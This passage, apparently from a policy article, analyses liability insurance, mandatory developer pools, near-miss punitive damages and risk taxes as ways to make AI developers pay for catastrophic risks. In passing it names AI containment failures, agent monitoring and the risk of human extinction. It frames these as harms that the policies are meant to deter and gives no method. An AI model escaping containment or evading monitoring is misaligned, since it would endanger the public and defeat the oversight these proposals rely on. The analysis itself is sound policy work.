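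CSIS and Weil also disagree about what insurance is for. CSIS worries that American businesses will adopt AI more slowly if they cannot insure it, and wants to make cover available, which implies that public policy should bring high premiums down. Weil thinks the system is working if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium. A high premium may be the first time developers have had to pay for a danger they have been imposing on other people. Two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect the market to make cover available without intervention, as it eventually did for cyber insurance.

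### Where pooling breaks down

Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that many customers' premiums pay for a few customers' accidents. A fault in one widely used AI model could hurt thousands of businesses at once. An insurer with 10,000 such customers might have to pay claims to all of them together, as if it had insured a single very large business.

A pool of developers has the same weakness. In the five-firm example, the other four can pay $1.2 trillion only if the disaster leaves their own value largely intact. If frightened investors cut that value in half, the four can pay at most $800 billion and the victims bear the other $400 billion. Market value also isn't cash, and four developers selling their data centres at once would get poor prices. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, a figure both Friedman and Weil use for scale, and the combined value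 of all five firms would cover an eighth of that.

Insurers also have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Weil answers that they insured satellites and reactors without such a history, and need only a price they are prepared to stand behind. They could charge more when a developer's systems are hard to assess, which would reward openness. Trout's review of past cases gives this some support. Insurers have usually coped with known dangers they could not measure precisely, but they have failed badly with dangers they had not imagined. Before September 11, 2001, many American insurers included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

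Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) describe an exercise in which the US Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario each year and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI. It would help insurers set the size of policies and pools, but to set premiums they would also need to know how likely a disaster is, which the exercise does not estimate.

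For the most extreme losses, even a well-informed insurer has the wrong incentive. An insurer with $5 billion of capital loses the same amount in a $50 billion disaster as in a $5 trillion one, so it has no reason to charge more for the second. Weil therefore expects insurers to price risk honestly only for losses they can pay, and wants them to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. The precautions that prevent smaller accidents, such as better containment and closer monitoring of agents, should also make the largest ones less likely. That is plausible for the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face breach, but this approach would miss a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

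Mandatory pooling is harder to enforce against foreign developers. An American court can order a Chinese company to pay into the pool but may find few assets to seize. If that company causes a disaster, the American members must either pay for damage caused by a rival they could not inspect or leave the victims uncovered. A government could require a deposit before a foreign company sells its services in the country, but this would not work well for models that anyone can download, since they can spread without a sale.

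A pool could also keep out small companies. A start-up with $10 million in revenue could not pay $120 million for a $2 billion policy or survive a bill for a giant competitor's mistake. Risk weights would lower its share, and Trout suggests that required cover could grow with a company's activity. But exempting small developers altogether would be dangerous if one of them could build a model as capable as the leaders'. Established companies running a mutual might also set entry conditions to suit themselves, so an outside regulator would probably have to approve them.

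### Damages for near misses

No pool can compensate the victims of a disaster that kills everyone or destroys the courts. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages earlier, when a developer nearly causes such a disaster. These damages would go beyond compensation for the harm done and be large enough to make the developer pay for the greater risk it had taken.

Suppose a careless practice leads to one serious containment failure every ten years, and one in 1,000 of these failures would turn into a $10 trillion catastrophe. The practice then causes an expected catastrophic loss of $1 billion a year. If a court awards $10 billion after each failure, the developer also pays $1 billion a year on average, and the court can collect the money before a catastrophe could make that impossible. A company worth $400 billion could afford this. But if one failure in ten would turn into a catastrophe,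 the award would have to be $1 trillion, which is more than the company is worth. Such awards therefore work best for dangers that are likely to cause many smaller failures before a catastrophic one.

Someone has to estimate how close the near miss came to disaster, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A containment failure that caused $10 million in damage would rarely support a punitive award above $100 million, a hundredth of what the example requires. Legislators might avoid this limit by setting a civil penalty instead.

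Large penalties would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. If they hid half of them, the award in the example would have to double to $20 billion, which would make hiding them even more tempting. Large penalties therefore conflict with the incident database that CSIS recommends. CSIS bases its proposal on an aviation database, to which pilots report their mistakes partly because reporting gives them some protection from punishment. CSIS would make reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure compulsory but keep the reports out of lawsuits, so victims and prosecutors would need another way to learn of the incidents. A compromise might protect companies that report minor failures promptly and reserve the heaviest penalties for serious failures and for concealment.

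Trout suggests charging developers in advance for the risk of uninsurable disasters. The government would act as insurer of last resort and collect a premium from each developer according to the risk it creates. For human extinction, the premium would be a tax, because no policy could pay out, and the government could spend the money on safety. In the example, the premium would be the same $1 billion a year. Developers would owe it whether or not a near miss came to light, but the government would have to estimate the risk before any failure provided evidence.
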